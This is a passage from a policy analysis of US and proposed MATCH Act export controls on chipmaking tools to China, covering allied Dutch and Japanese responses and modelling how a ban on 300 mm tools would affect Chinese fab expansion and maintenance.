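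Changing suppliers takes time because engineers tune each production step to a particular machine and have to requalify the process on a new one, though they have less to redo at a fab still under construction. Orders lost by American companies would also strengthen their rivals, because toolmakers pay for the next generation of machines largely out of current sales.

The House Select Committee on the CCP found signs that controls were already shifting business in this way. ASML and Tokyo Electron, the two non-American companies among the five toolmakers, substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese companies over their respective fiscal years 2022 to 2024, as the United States tightened its rules on American sellers. Partial data for early 2025 showed a slight decrease.

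The committee counted a company as "restricted" if it was on the Entity List, the government's list of Chinese military companies or a list that limits American investment. Of these, only the Entity List directly restricts exports, so American toolmakers could still legally sell to some of the companies in the count.

The rise in revenue also coincided with a boom in Chinese spending at the five toolmakers, which grew by 66 percent between 2022 and 2024, from about $23 billion to $38 billion, and reached 39 percent of their worldwide revenue. ASML and Tokyo Electron would probably have sold more to restricted companies in such a market even if no American competitor had lost an order. The committee has better evidence that American toolmakers sold far less than ASML and Tokyo Electron to companies that were already restricted at the time of sale. Even this comparison does not measure how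 many orders American toolmakers lost to the other two. Tokyo Electron's growth could have come from such orders, but most of ASML's could not, because its scanners have no American equivalent.

The MATCH Act's sponsors nevertheless treat the pattern as established. The press release *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) describes allied companies as "backfilling" for American ones. In an endorsement included in the release, McGuire notes that chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China, the second-largest Japanese export and the third-largest American export. The allies therefore have at least as much at stake in these sales as the United States does.

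### How US law could reach a Dutch scanner

The foreign direct product rule is the main legal way to bring allies' tools under a US ban. Suppose ASML wants to ship an NXT:1980i, one of the older immersion scanners, from the Netherlands to one of the 16 Chinese entities with the Footnote 5 label.

The scanner contains many ordinary chips, which run its motors, sensors and computers. Some come from American companies. Others come from Europe or Asia, but their designers probably used American software, and the fabs that made them almost certainly used machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA. ASML also has an American subsidiary, Cymer, which makes light sources in San Diego for ASML's scanners.

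The US government can claim authority over a foreign-made machine in two ways. The older test, known as de minimis, covers a foreign product bound for China if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value. A Dutch scanner may well fall below that threshold. The second, the foreign direct product rule, has no minimum percentage. It originally covered goods made directly with certain American technology, or in plants whose main equipment came from that technology. The versions BIS wrote for chipmaking tools in December 2024 also cover a machine that contains a chip made in such a plant, so a single chip can be enough. This is why the House Select Committee says the United States can "legally and straightforwardly" apply the rule to any foreign-made chipmaking tool.

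Each version of the rule covers only specified goods and buyers, so a sale can fall under US jurisdiction without needing a licence. One version covers certain advanced tools sold anywhere in China, while the Footnote 5 version covers a much longer list of tools but only for the 16 labelled entities. ASML's sale falls under the Footnote 5 version, so ASML would need a licence from BIS as well as one from the Dutch government, and BIS would normally refuse.

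BIS exempts companies from the additional US licence requirement when they export these foreign-made tools from any of 33 listed countries. The list includes the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan. BIS left the exempt governments to run their own controls, so whether the Chinese buyer gets the scanner depends on Dutch policy.

To extend the 300 mm ban to allied companies, BIS would need to write a new version of the rule that covers every 300 mm tool and every buyer in China, and suspend the exemption for any country that had not adopted the same restrictions. The House Select Committee in effect recommends both steps, but would have the administration try "incentives and leverage" first. A separate recommendation would use the same authority to stop all sales of allied tools to restricted companies, regardless of wafer size. Neither recommendation sets a deadline for the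 allies.

BIS would find its legal claim hard to enforce. It has no police powers in the Netherlands, but it can fine ASML's American operations or cut off the American parts ASML needs. Severe penalties would also hurt the United States, because TSMC's Arizona plants, Intel and Micron depend on ASML's machines and engineers. The threat is therefore more credible as a way to stop particular shipments than to punish the company.

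### What the MATCH Act would ban

The MATCH Act would set a timetable for carrying out that threat. An early draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), is dated 27 March. Its country-wide part restricts chokepoint tools for China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and its entity-based part restricts nearly everything for certain Chinese companies.

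The draft does not mention wafer size. It defines a chokepoint tool as one that no country of concern makes in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's product. Agencies led by BIS and the State Department would have 60 days to draw up the list and would review it every year. Some tools must be on it whatever the agencies decide:

- tools that already need a licence for every destination in a country of concern
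- all immersion scanners, whatever their overlay
- deposition and etching tools for through-silicon vias
- cryogenic etching tools
- cobalt deposition tools

The agencies would also presume that tools in classes 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 belong on the list unless they decided otherwise. Under the draft, only Chinese production on the day the act becomes law would count, so if a Chinese company began making a comparable machine a year later, that would not allow foreign suppliers to sell theirs.

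An amended version dropped cryogenic etching machines from the mandatory list. These machines chill the wafer far below freezing while they etch, which helps them cut the deep holes in modern NAND memory. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron both make them. Under the March draft's structure, the agencies could still add the machines if they met the general definition, so the removal would not guarantee that exports could continue.

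The entity-based part covers the CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC groups. Their plants would lose access to every item the United States can claim jurisdiction over. The draft interprets ownership broadly, counting any plant that one of the groups has ever controlled and any company with which one has a joint venture or even a research agreement. It would also cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign components by treating them like the five chipmaking groups.

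Both parts forbid servicing as well as sales. Servicing covers installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, troubleshooting and maintenance advice, whether done on site or remotely. ASML would therefore have to stop supporting immersion scanners that Chinese customers already own, which would affect those fabs' output. The country-wide controls exempt foreign-owned fabs already operating in China when the act takes effect, as long as they remain foreign-owned.

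Diplomacy would start as soon as the act became law. After 150 days, the agencies would have to certify that every allied country that makes these tools had adopted equivalent controls, or else name those that had not. They would have to impose US controls for the countries they named. They could delay this once, by up to 90 days, if allies were taking "concrete, verifiable steps". If the president signed a law with these deadlines at the end of December 2026, the allies would have until about the end of May 2027, or late August with the delay.

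The draft would extend American jurisdiction to any foreign item that contains controlled American content. It also presumes that the chips inside a foreign machine come from American technology, which would make it difficult for a toolmaker to argue that its product was outside that jurisdiction. Alternatively, the agencies could restrict what foreign companies do with essential American components. This might provoke less legal dispute, because the United States would be setting conditions on goods that leave its own territory. The act would expire after five years.

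Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim announced a companion bill on 2 April, and their summary differs from the House draft in several ways. It names the five chipmaking groups but not the Chinese toolmakers. It exempts US- and allied-controlled fabs without requiring them to exist already. It also says US controls would follow if allies could not "demonstrate progress" within 150 days. Under the House draft, an ally that shows progress gets only the 90-day delay, and it must adopt equivalent controls in full to avoid the US ones. Some of these differences may be in wording rather than substance, because a summary is less precise than a bill.

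Neither version of the act would ban all 300 mm tools. A Chinese company outside the covered groups could still equip a mature-chip line with any foreign machine not on the chokepoint list. The scope of that list would depend on the agencies. If they compared Chinese machines strictly with the market leader's, it could cover a large share of 300 mm equipment, perhaps including dry scanners. The table compares the March draft with the rules in force and the committee's proposal.

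| Case | Rules in force | MATCH Act, March 2026 House draft | 300 mm proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Dutch immersion scanner for a Chinese-owned fab making mature chips | Allowed with a Dutch licence | Refused | Refused |
| Japanese 300 mm tool, not on Japan's list, for an SMIC fab | Largely allowed | Refused | Refused |
| 300 mm tool that Chinese firms make equally well and in volume, for a mature-chip fab outside the covered groups | Allowed | Generally allowed | Licence needed, which BIS could grant |
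| Allied government does not match US controls | Exemption for 33 countries applies | US controls after 150 days, or 240 with the delay | US controls, with no fixed date |

### Where the act stands in Congress

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach the act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators then had to agree on a single text.

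Press reports in the second week of December disagreed about whether the defense bill would include the MATCH Act. On the morning of 8 December, the Dutch technology site IO+ reported in *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the proposal was too broad, needed amendment and might slip to the following year. The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out later that day, with a time stamp of 5:30 p.m. It includes the MATCH Act, according to the Reuters report *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), so Gallego's doubts about its inclusion are out of date.

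The act is still not law. Reuters reported that the House could vote on the defence bill as soon as that week. The text was due to go before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to both chambers for final votes, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news article.

Negotiators also weakened the act, according to McGuire, who told Reuters that it would still ban the use of US technology in exports of "several critical advanced tools" that China can now buy. Techkoll, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the act also presses allies to stop servicing tools at Chinese fabs. Both central ideas of the March draft therefore seem to have survived, though its exact tool list and deadlines may not have.

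### What the allied and Chinese governments object to

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States making the decision. "The Netherlands decides its own export control policy," the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said in early December, adding that Dutch companies decide for themselves where they export. He cut short a visit to Qatar to spend two days lobbying in Washington, and said the Netherlands "cannot accept this law coming into effect" (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). In November the government had told Politico that the act's reach over ASML's Chinese sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

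The Dutch also object on economic grounds. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), as much as $9 billion of ASML's sales is at risk, which is probably close to the company's entire Chinese business. The investment bank JP Morgan predicted a smaller loss in early December, cutting its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent because it expected the act to end Chinese sales of less advanced machines.

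In June the Dutch government joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI, hoping to prevent the act by persuading Congress that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary. The European Commission has backed the Dutch objection to unilateral restrictions. Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

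Japan's government appears to have said much less in public about the act, although Tokyo Electron, Canon and Nikon could all lose sales. When it introduced its own controls in 2023, it avoided naming China as the target and presented them as part of Japan's responsibility for international peace and security. A US law that names Chinese companies and sets Japan a deadline would make this position hard to maintain.

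When lawmakers moved in July to add the act and the two chip bills to the defence bill, China's government denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China's ability to retaliate gives allied governments another reason for caution.

### Would the allies go along?

Past behaviour is the best reason to expect the Netherlands and Japan to comply. Both countries introduced their own control lists within a year of the US rules of October 2022. The United States had also claimed control over exports of two Dutch machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, and in 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing them.

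The March draft allows the same solution. If an ally adopted equivalent controls, the agencies could lift US controls on that ally's exports, and the ally's own officials would handle the licences. The Dutch government could then say it had made the decision itself. But it would not be entirely free to choose, because the agencies would have to restore US controls within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its own.

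The cost may also be bearable. Some of the toolmakers acknowledged to the House Select Committee that they do not need the Chinese market for long-term growth. JP Morgan's forecast for ASML is a 10 percent loss of revenue two years ahead, which a company can survive.

Companies might comply even if their governments objected. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 after the United States applied the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU invoked a law that forbade European companies to obey them, but most large companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more. ASML depends on American customers and parts at least as heavily as those companies did.

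The Dutch government has stronger reasons to resist this time, however. Its earlier controls still let ASML sell older immersion scanners to many Chinese fabs and maintain them, and the act would end both. Enforcing a law is also politically damaging for a government that has publicly called it unacceptable. The Dutch government might respond with partial controls, argue that they have "the same practical effect", as the March draft allows, and leave US officials to decide whether to start a dispute. Since 2023 the EU has also had an anti-coercion law, which permits trade countermeasures against a foreign government that tries to force a policy change.

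Toolmakers could also try to remove American parts. The satellite industry offers a precedent. After Congress placed commercial satellites under arms-export rules in 1999, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space sold satellites advertised as free of controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. A scanner would be harder to free from US rules. ASML could seek light sources from Gigaphoton, a Japanese company that makes comparable lasers. But replacing American chips with European or Asian ones would not help if the fabs that made them used American machines, as nearly all fabs do. A toolmaker would need chips from a production line with no American equipment, which China is trying harder than any other country to build.

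In the short run, toolmakers cannot realistically escape US controls by removing American parts from a machine as complex as a scanner. Over a decade or more, the threat of controls could still lead foreign companies to locate new research and choose new suppliers outside the United States, which would weaken American leverage in later disputes. By contrast, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation argues in a release from Senator Pete Ricketts's office that the United States has already borne the costs of controls while foreign suppliers exploited the gaps, and that only a firm choice between matching US controls and facing US enforcement will close them.

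The 300 mm proposal would require far more of the allies than the MATCH Act does. ASML would lose nearly all its sales of new machines in China, including dry scanners used to make older kinds of chip, and Tokyo Electron would lose most of its business there. The Dutch and Japanese governments have defended their existing lists as security measures aimed at particular technologies. They could plausibly defend a list of chokepoint tools in the same way, but would struggle to do so for a rule that also blocks sales to a plant making 65 nm chips for cars.

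## What a ban would do to new chip capacity in China

A ban that covered Dutch and Japanese machines would first affect Chinese fabs that are under construction or partly equipped. A finished fab already has its machines, so its output depends more on spare parts and servicing than on new purchases. How much new capacity China lost would depend on how much Chinese companies plan to build, what they have already bought and which type of machine runs out first.

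### Who is building, and how much

China's demand for blank wafers gives a rough measure of its total 300 mm capacity. Xi'an Eswin, a Chinese wafer maker, is aiming for 1.2 million 300 mm wafers a month in 2026, which would meet about 40 percent of domestic demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *China pushes for 70% homegrown silicon wafer use*. Total demand would then be about 3 million wafers a month (1.2 million ÷ 0.4). Capacity is probably somewhat lower, because fabs also use wafers to test and calibrate their machines. SEMI, the industry's trade association, forecast in 2023 that fabs in China would reach a capacity of 2.4 million wafers a month in 2026. Both figures include plants owned by foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC.

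Figures for individual companies are rougher and mostly date from 2025. In September 2025, SMIC reported a capacity of just over 1 million wafers a month in 200 mm equivalents. Dividing by 2.25 converts that to about 450,000 wafers at 300 mm, but the total includes SMIC's 200 mm lines, so its actual 300 mm capacity was probably nearer 300,000. Hua Hong designed its two 300 mm fabs in Wuxi for about 95,000 and 83,000 wafers a month. Industry estimates ranged from 200,000 to 300,000 for CXMT, which makes DRAM, and from 130,000 to 150,000 for YMTC, which makes NAND. Capacity is hardest to estimate for the fabs linked to Huawei, because several are unfinished and their owners disclose almost nothing.

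SMIC, which has published the most about its plans, announced four 300 mm plants between 2020 and 2022, in Beijing, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Tianjin. Their combined planned capacity is 340,000 wafers a month, mainly for 28 nm and older chips, and SMIC has been equipping them in stages. It is also expanding plants in Beijing for 7 nm and 14 nm chips, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*. Hua Hong's planned 7 nm line is small by comparison.

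Most of the growth is therefore in mature chips. Bloomberg estimates that China will have more than 40 percent of the world's capacity for them by the early 2030s, according to *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026), a brief from the Washington policy group Silverado. The forecast depends on Chinese fabs being able to keep buying foreign machines, so a ban on 300 mm tools would put it in doubt.

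### What Chinese companies have already bought

China imported a record $51.1 billion of chipmaking tools in 2025, 4 percent more than in 2024, according to Silverado's analysis of Chinese customs data. Japan and the Netherlands were the largest sources, followed by Singapore and the United States.

The American share fell from 23 percent in 2016 to 9 percent, or about $4.6 billion, in 2025. The drop overstates the decline of American companies in the Chinese market, because customs data record where a machine comes from, not who owns the factory. Applied Materials and Lam Research build many of their machines in Singapore and Malaysia. A US rule that covered only shipments from American soil would not apply to these sales.

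Chinese chipmakers still spend most of their tool budgets on imports. Chinese-made machines made up only about 23 percent of the value of their new purchases, according to 이 (2026), *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times.

Lithography was the largest import category in 2025. The table shows estimates of how many immersion scanners ASML sold to Chinese customers from 2022 to 2024, calculated by multiplying its worldwide shipments by the Chinese shares that the House Select Committee on the CCP obtained.

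| Year | ASML immersion scanners shipped worldwide | Chinese share | Estimated Chinese purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 81 | 26% | 21 |
| 2023 | 125 | 45% | 56 |
| 2024 | 129 | 70% | 90 |

*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, also puts the 2024 figure at 90 machines and values them at $5 billion to $7 billion, or roughly $56 million to $78 million each. AEI argues that the gap between the first US controls in 2022 and the wider Dutch ones of September 2024 gave Chinese firms two years to stockpile.

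ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners worldwide in 2025, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. How many went to China is less clear, but the country is expected to account for about a fifth of ASML's 2026 sales, which suggests that its rush to buy has eased.

Estimates of China's total stock of immersion scanners agree fairly well. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reported 343, including 270 ASML machines that can make 7 nm chips. The pseudonymous lithography writer @lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*, estimates 350. If these totals are right, Chinese companies bought about half of their immersion scanners between 2022 and 2024.

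Shilov's headline calls the machines a stockpile, while @lithos_graphein describes them as in operation. Only machines still in storage can equip a new fab without taking capacity from an existing one.

The Financial Times reported on 7 September 2026 that CXMT and YMTC had stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, according to The Next Web's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. This claim is narrower than press reports that month suggesting that Chinese chipmakers held a three-year buffer. It does not cover SMIC, Hua Hong or the Huawei-linked fabs, and it concerns only one supplier's machines. A memory maker with three years of spare scanners could still run out of etching or inspection tools in months.

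### Which machine runs out first

Because every wafer has to pass through every kind of tool, extra machines of one type cannot make up for a shortage of another. A simple model of a fab's capacity, C, is

C = min(stockᵢ ÷ needᵢ)

where stockᵢ is the number of machines of type i that the fab has, and needᵢ is the number it requires for each unit of capacity. The fab works out this ratio for each type of machine, and the lowest one sets its limit.

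AEI puts the maximum for an immersion scanner at about 2.4 million passes a year, assuming 275 wafers an hour without a break. A working scanner loses time to maintenance, product changes and waiting for wafers. If it achieves 60 percent of the maximum, it makes about 1.44 million passes a year. A 28 nm wafer needs perhaps a dozen immersion exposures, so a line that processes 10,000 wafers a month needs one scanner (10,000 × 12 exposures × 12 months = 1.44 million passes a year).

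In 2021 SMIC announced an $8.87 billion plant in Shanghai with a capacity of 100,000 wafers a month for chips at 28 nm and older nodes. Tools make up 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced fab, according to McGuire. If the share is similar at 28 nm, the plant's tools would cost $6.2 billion to $7.1 billion. The plant would need ten immersion scanners, which at AEI's prices would account for about 8 to 13 percent of the tool budget. A ban on immersion scanners would block that part of the spending, while a ban on 300 mm tools would block nearly all of it.

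Suppose a ban begins when such a fab is partly equipped. The numbers of the other tools it needs are plausible assumptions, and the numbers already on site are invented for the example.

| Tool | Needed for 100,000 wafers a month | On site when the ban begins | Capacity this allows, wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | 10 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Dry scanners | 30 | 15 | 50,000 |
| Etching tools | 250 | 200 | 80,000 |
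| Inspection and measurement tools | 500 | 150 | 30,000 |

A ban on all 300 mm tool imports would limit the fab to 30,000 wafers a month, because it lacks inspection tools. That is 70,000 fewer than planned. A ban on immersion scanners alone would not reduce planned capacity, because the fab could buy everything else and reach the full 100,000.

If the fab instead has only three immersion scanners on site, either ban would limit it to 30,000 wafers a month, so the wider one would add nothing. How much a 300 mm ban adds therefore depends on whether Chinese companies have stockpiled scanners more heavily than other machines. The three-year claim suggests that CXMT and YMTC have done so.

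Chinese toolmakers could relieve some of these shortages. If they supplied all the missing etching and inspection tools in the example, capacity would rise to 50,000 wafers a month, and dry scanners would then set the limit. A ban on one type of machine can fail once China makes a good substitute, so the best argument for a broad ban is that it would keep limiting capacity until Chinese toolmakers could replace every important type.

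In the model, Chinese companies could also process many more wafers by pooling their tools. Suppose one fab has enough scanners for 100,000 wafers a month but enough inspection tools for only 30,000, while a second fab has the reverse. They can process a total of 60,000 wafers a month separately, or 130,000 if they pool their machines. An export ban cannot easily prevent this, but moving and requalifying machines is slow, and rival companies would need a reason to cooperate. State owners or local governments could provide one.

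A fab's tool needs are also somewhat flexible. It can inspect fewer wafers and accept more defects, or use an immersion scanner for a layer that normally needs only a dry one. A shortage would reduce yield and raise costs before it stopped expansion, so growth would probably end less abruptly than the model predicts.

### Effects by type of chip

A 7 nm logic wafer goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to AEI, and without EUV machines a fab must expose each of the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times. If about 45 of the wafer's exposures need an immersion scanner, a fab needs nearly four scanners to process 10,000 wafers a month, compared with one at 28 nm.

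Even so, China has far more immersion scanners than its current advanced logic lines need. At the same assumed speed, 27 machines (a tenth of the 270 in Shilov's count) could support about 72,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. Most outside estimates put China's 7 nm capacity in the tens of thousands of wafers a month.

AEI calculates that the 90 scanners bought in 2024 could support production of several million 7 nm-class wafers. This is an upper limit based on lithography alone, and it assumes that all the scanners are used for 7 nm chips and that no other tool is in short supply.

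A ban on new immersion scanners would not necessarily stop China from adding advanced logic capacity, because the government could direct fabs to move scanners from mature lines to advanced ones. Each 10,000 wafers a month gained at 7 nm would remove nearly 40,000 at 28 nm. A ban on 300 mm tools would make this shift harder by also cutting off the other tools that multipatterning requires.

The ban would matter less to fabs that have already lost some foreign suppliers. SMIC South, which has China's largest 7 nm line, is completely cut off from American technology, according to McGuire, but has kept expanding with help from allied toolmakers. A 300 mm ban would also cut it off from Dutch and Japanese machines, as would the March draft of the MATCH Act.

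The DRAM maker CXMT has more to lose from a change in the rules, because it could still buy American tools as of September 2025. DRAM makers print their finest layers with immersion scanners and then etch very deep, narrow holes for the capacitors. A scanner ban alone would take years to limit CXMT if it really holds a three-year stock. A 300 mm ban could limit it much sooner because it would also cover etching, deposition and inspection tools. The March draft would affect CXMT similarly, but not a new DRAM company outside the five groups it names.

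**NAND.** Because NAND grows mainly by stacking layers, a ban on immersion scanners alone would probably have little effect for several years.

YMTC has had a strong reason to find Chinese suppliers since it was added to the Entity List in December 2022. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that the company now aims for 70 percent domestic tools, although its advanced NAND still depends on foreign ones. A 300 mm ban would cut off the Japanese and Dutch machines in the remaining 30 percent. The model implies that losing even a small share of tools could halt expansion if no Chinese machine was good enough to replace one of them.

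The 300 mm proposal differs most from the current rules and the MATCH Act in its effect on mature logic. An unlisted company building a 55 nm fab would lose little under a ban on immersion scanners, because 55 nm chips need only dry ones. Under a 300 mm ban, it would also lose access to dry scanners and almost all the other tools it needs.

Chinese customers bought 36 percent of the dry scanners ASML sold in 2022 and 64 percent in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Under the MATCH Act, a company outside the five groups could keep buying dry scanners unless the agencies put the machines on the chokepoint list.

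At 28 nm, fabs need both kinds of scanner, so the narrower ban would have more effect. But a company without a stockpile could still buy used immersion scanners from another Chinese fab or pay that fab to process the difficult layers.

### How long expansion could continue

Fabs could go on expanding for some time after deliveries stopped. They would first install any machines they had in storage. It usually takes several months to install and qualify a tool, and a new line often needs a year or more to reach its planned volume. The first finished wafers then come out about three months after they enter the line. A rough estimate is

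time until growth ends ≈ years of stock of the scarcest tool + about one year to install it and fill the line

With three years' stock of scanners, CXMT and YMTC could expand for about four years under a ban on scanners alone, so if the ban began in mid-2027, lithography would not limit them until about 2031. Less is known about their stocks of other tools. If they hold six months to a year's worth, a ban on 300 mm tools that began on the same date would end most of their expansion between late 2028 and mid-2029, unless Chinese toolmakers could supply replacements.

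A DRAM maker's three-year stock could be about 25 immersion scanners rather than hundreds. If it adds 50,000 wafers a month of capacity each year and each wafer needs about 20 immersion exposures, it would use about eight new scanners a year (50,000 × 20 × 12 ÷ 1.44 million exposures per scanner). A stock that small would fit with @lithos_graphein's view that nearly all of China's immersion scanners are running.

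Chinese companies would also try to buy more before a ban took effect, as they did before the Dutch controls, but this time they may not get much. Some leading foreign suppliers now take up to 24 months to deliver, according to the ChinaTechNews.com article *Chinese Chip Toolmakers Post 400% Profit Surge* (2026). In August, *“신규도 중고도 없다”…中 반도체 장비업계, 공급난이 기회* (김, 2026) reported that used machines are scarce too. Demand for AI chips is the main cause of both shortages.

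Under the March draft of the MATCH Act, US controls would begin 150 to 240 days after the Act became law. At current delivery times, many tools ordered after enactment would arrive too late. Chinese buyers who ordered earlier could still receive their tools in time, especially if toolmakers moved them ahead of customers elsewhere. A long public debate in Congress gives buyers time to place those earlier orders.

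The table gives rough estimates for the two bans, counted from the day deliveries stop. They assume that Chinese toolmakers improve little in the meantime and that existing machines keep working.

| Type of chip | Only immersion scanners stop | All 300 mm tools stop |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | Expansion continues for several years if fabs move scanners from mature lines | Expansion slows sharply after 1 to 2 years |
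| DRAM | About 4 years of further expansion for CXMT | 1.5 to 2 years |
| NAND | Little effect for at least 4 years | About 2 years, longer for lines with mostly Chinese tools |
| Mature logic, 28 to 45 nm | 1 to 3 years, depending on each company's stock | 1 to 2 years |
| Mature logic, older than 45 nm | Almost no effect | 1 to 2 years, with some growth afterwards on Chinese tools |

These estimates cover only when growth would slow. Stopping new sales would not by itself reduce the output of a fab whose existing machines still worked. Output would fall only if parts wore out and servicing stopped, or if chipmakers took machines from one line to equip another.

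### Would production "grind to a halt"?

The House Select Committee on the CCP predicts that without the five toolmakers' sales, China's production of advanced chips "would grind to a halt" and its production of foundational chips (those from 16/14 nm up to 40 nm) would stop growing.

Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese company trying to enter the DRAM market, is one clear precedent. It went on the Entity List in 2018 and nearly went out of business, according to McGuire. It had not yet reached volume production when American toolmakers withdrew, so it lacked both a full set of machines and enough experience to run them alone. A new Chinese fab would be in much the same position under a 300 mm ban, except that it could now get more help within China.

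SMIC's experience shows that an established fab can keep operating after losing three of its five main suppliers. Since the US put it on the Entity List in 2020, SMIC has made 7 nm chips, and it still makes them at a site with no access to American suppliers, though the committee reports that its advanced capacity has grown only a little. Tools and servicing from allied countries helped, so SMIC's case doesn't fully test what would happen if every foreign company left.

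For advanced chips, the prediction is wrong if it refers only to a ban on sales. The scanners and other tools in China's 7 nm lines would keep working after the last delivery, and fabs could move more tools over from mature lines. A halt would be more plausible if foreign companies also stopped supplying parts and servicing, a step the committee recommends separately for advanced fabs.

The prediction about foundational chips is closer to correct. Making these chips requires immersion scanners for some layers and a full range of other machines, and new fabs spend most of their tool budgets on imports. Capacity growth would probably slow to a small fraction of its present rate within two years. Whether it stopped would depend on Chinese suppliers. Their machines made up about 35 percent of the tools installed at fabs in China in 2025, up from 25 percent a year earlier (Wang 2026, *Chinese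 chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*). These suppliers now have record orders extending into 2027, though component shortages could delay deliveries (Li 2026, *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*).

The Chinese government is already preparing fabs for such a ban. It requires new fabs to use a minimum share of Chinese tools before it grants a construction permit, a TrendForce analyst said in Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026). A fab designed under that rule would have fewer imported tools to replace when imports stopped.

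Scanners are the hardest of those gaps to fill, but a small number could support a lot of production at 28 nm. HotHardware reports a plan to build about 20 Chinese immersion scanners in 2027. If they matched the speed of ASML's scanners, they could support 200,000 wafers a month at 28 nm. At a quarter of that speed they would support 50,000, which would still contradict the committee's claim that capacity growth would cease.

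## Keeping existing Chinese fabs running

Estimates of how long Chinese fabs could keep expanding assume that their existing machines keep working. Those machines need a steady supply of parts and skilled labour, much of it from the companies that built them. The 300 mm proposal also covers components and consumables, whereas the House Select Committee on the CCP's separate recommendation to stop allied servicing applies only to advanced fabs. Visiting engineers might therefore still be allowed to service a mature-chip fab's machines, but the fab couldn't import the parts they need unless BIS made an exception.

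### What the machines need

An immersion scanner moves a wafer and a mask at high speed while keeping them aligned to within a few nanometres. Heat, vibration and wear gradually disturb that alignment, so engineers recalibrate the moving stages and the optics and adjust the software that corrects the remaining errors. The laser's discharge chambers wear out after billions of pulses, and the hood that holds water under the lens needs cleaning and eventually replacing.

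According to AEI, immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does the work at the Chinese fab itself. Lithos Graphien puts their uptime above 97 percent and says they can run for months without intervention. If a scanner breaks down badly, ASML sends a large crew within hours. Fabs that print their hardest 7 nm layers on a single scanner may depend on that crew more than others, because a breakdown holds up every wafer assigned to the machine.

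The gas that an etching tool uses to cut wafers also gradually damages the parts of the chamber around them. Technicians regularly replace the seals, the ring around the wafer and the plate that spreads the gas, then run test wafers until the etch rate settles. The vacuum pumps and the radio-frequency generators that power the plasma last longer but still need overhauls.

In a deposition tool, film builds up on the chamber walls as well as on the wafer. Film left on the walls flakes off and the particles ruin chips, so fabs clean the chamber with a reactive gas and periodically open it to change parts. Tools that deposit one atomic layer at a time also need fast gas valves, which can open and close millions of times a year.

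A fab's own technicians can do much of the routine work on etching and deposition tools. McGuire notes that toolmakers often design their machines to accept subsystems from several suppliers, which makes replacements easier to find. Lithography scanners are harder to support without ASML because it controls more of the parts, software and diagnostic information.

Poor maintenance usually reduces output well before a machine stops. For a group of scanners, the relationship is roughly

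output of good chips ∝ machines × uptime × yield ÷ (1 + rework rate)

where the rework rate is the share of exposures that the fab has to strip and repeat. At a rework rate of 30 percent, as Lithos Graphien points out, a fab needs 30 percent more scanners. To take invented figures, suppose uptime falls from 97 to 80 percent, rework rises from 3 to 20 percent and yield falls from 50 to 35 percent. The fab would then make only half as many good chips, even though none of its scanners had failed for good.

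Small losses at other tools also compound. In a process with 1,000 steps, if the share of chips that survive each step falls from 99.9 to 99.8 percent, the final yield falls from about 37 percent to 13.5 percent.

Fabs can slow the decline by stripping some machines to repair others. Suppose that each year 20 percent of a fleet of 350 scanners need a part that nobody in China can buy. After three years, 179 scanners would still work if the fabs repaired none of the broken ones, compared with about 310 if they stripped one broken scanner in five to repair the other four. But stripping helps little with parts that wear out at a similar rate in every machine, such as laser chambers.

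Some consumables could run out sooner than parts. Photoresist comes mostly from Japan, as @lithos_graphein notes, and it typically keeps for less than a year, so a fab cannot stockpile it for long. The committee's proposal covers consumables that are necessary for advanced chips but does not specify whether these include chemicals such as photoresist.

### How many machines are in China

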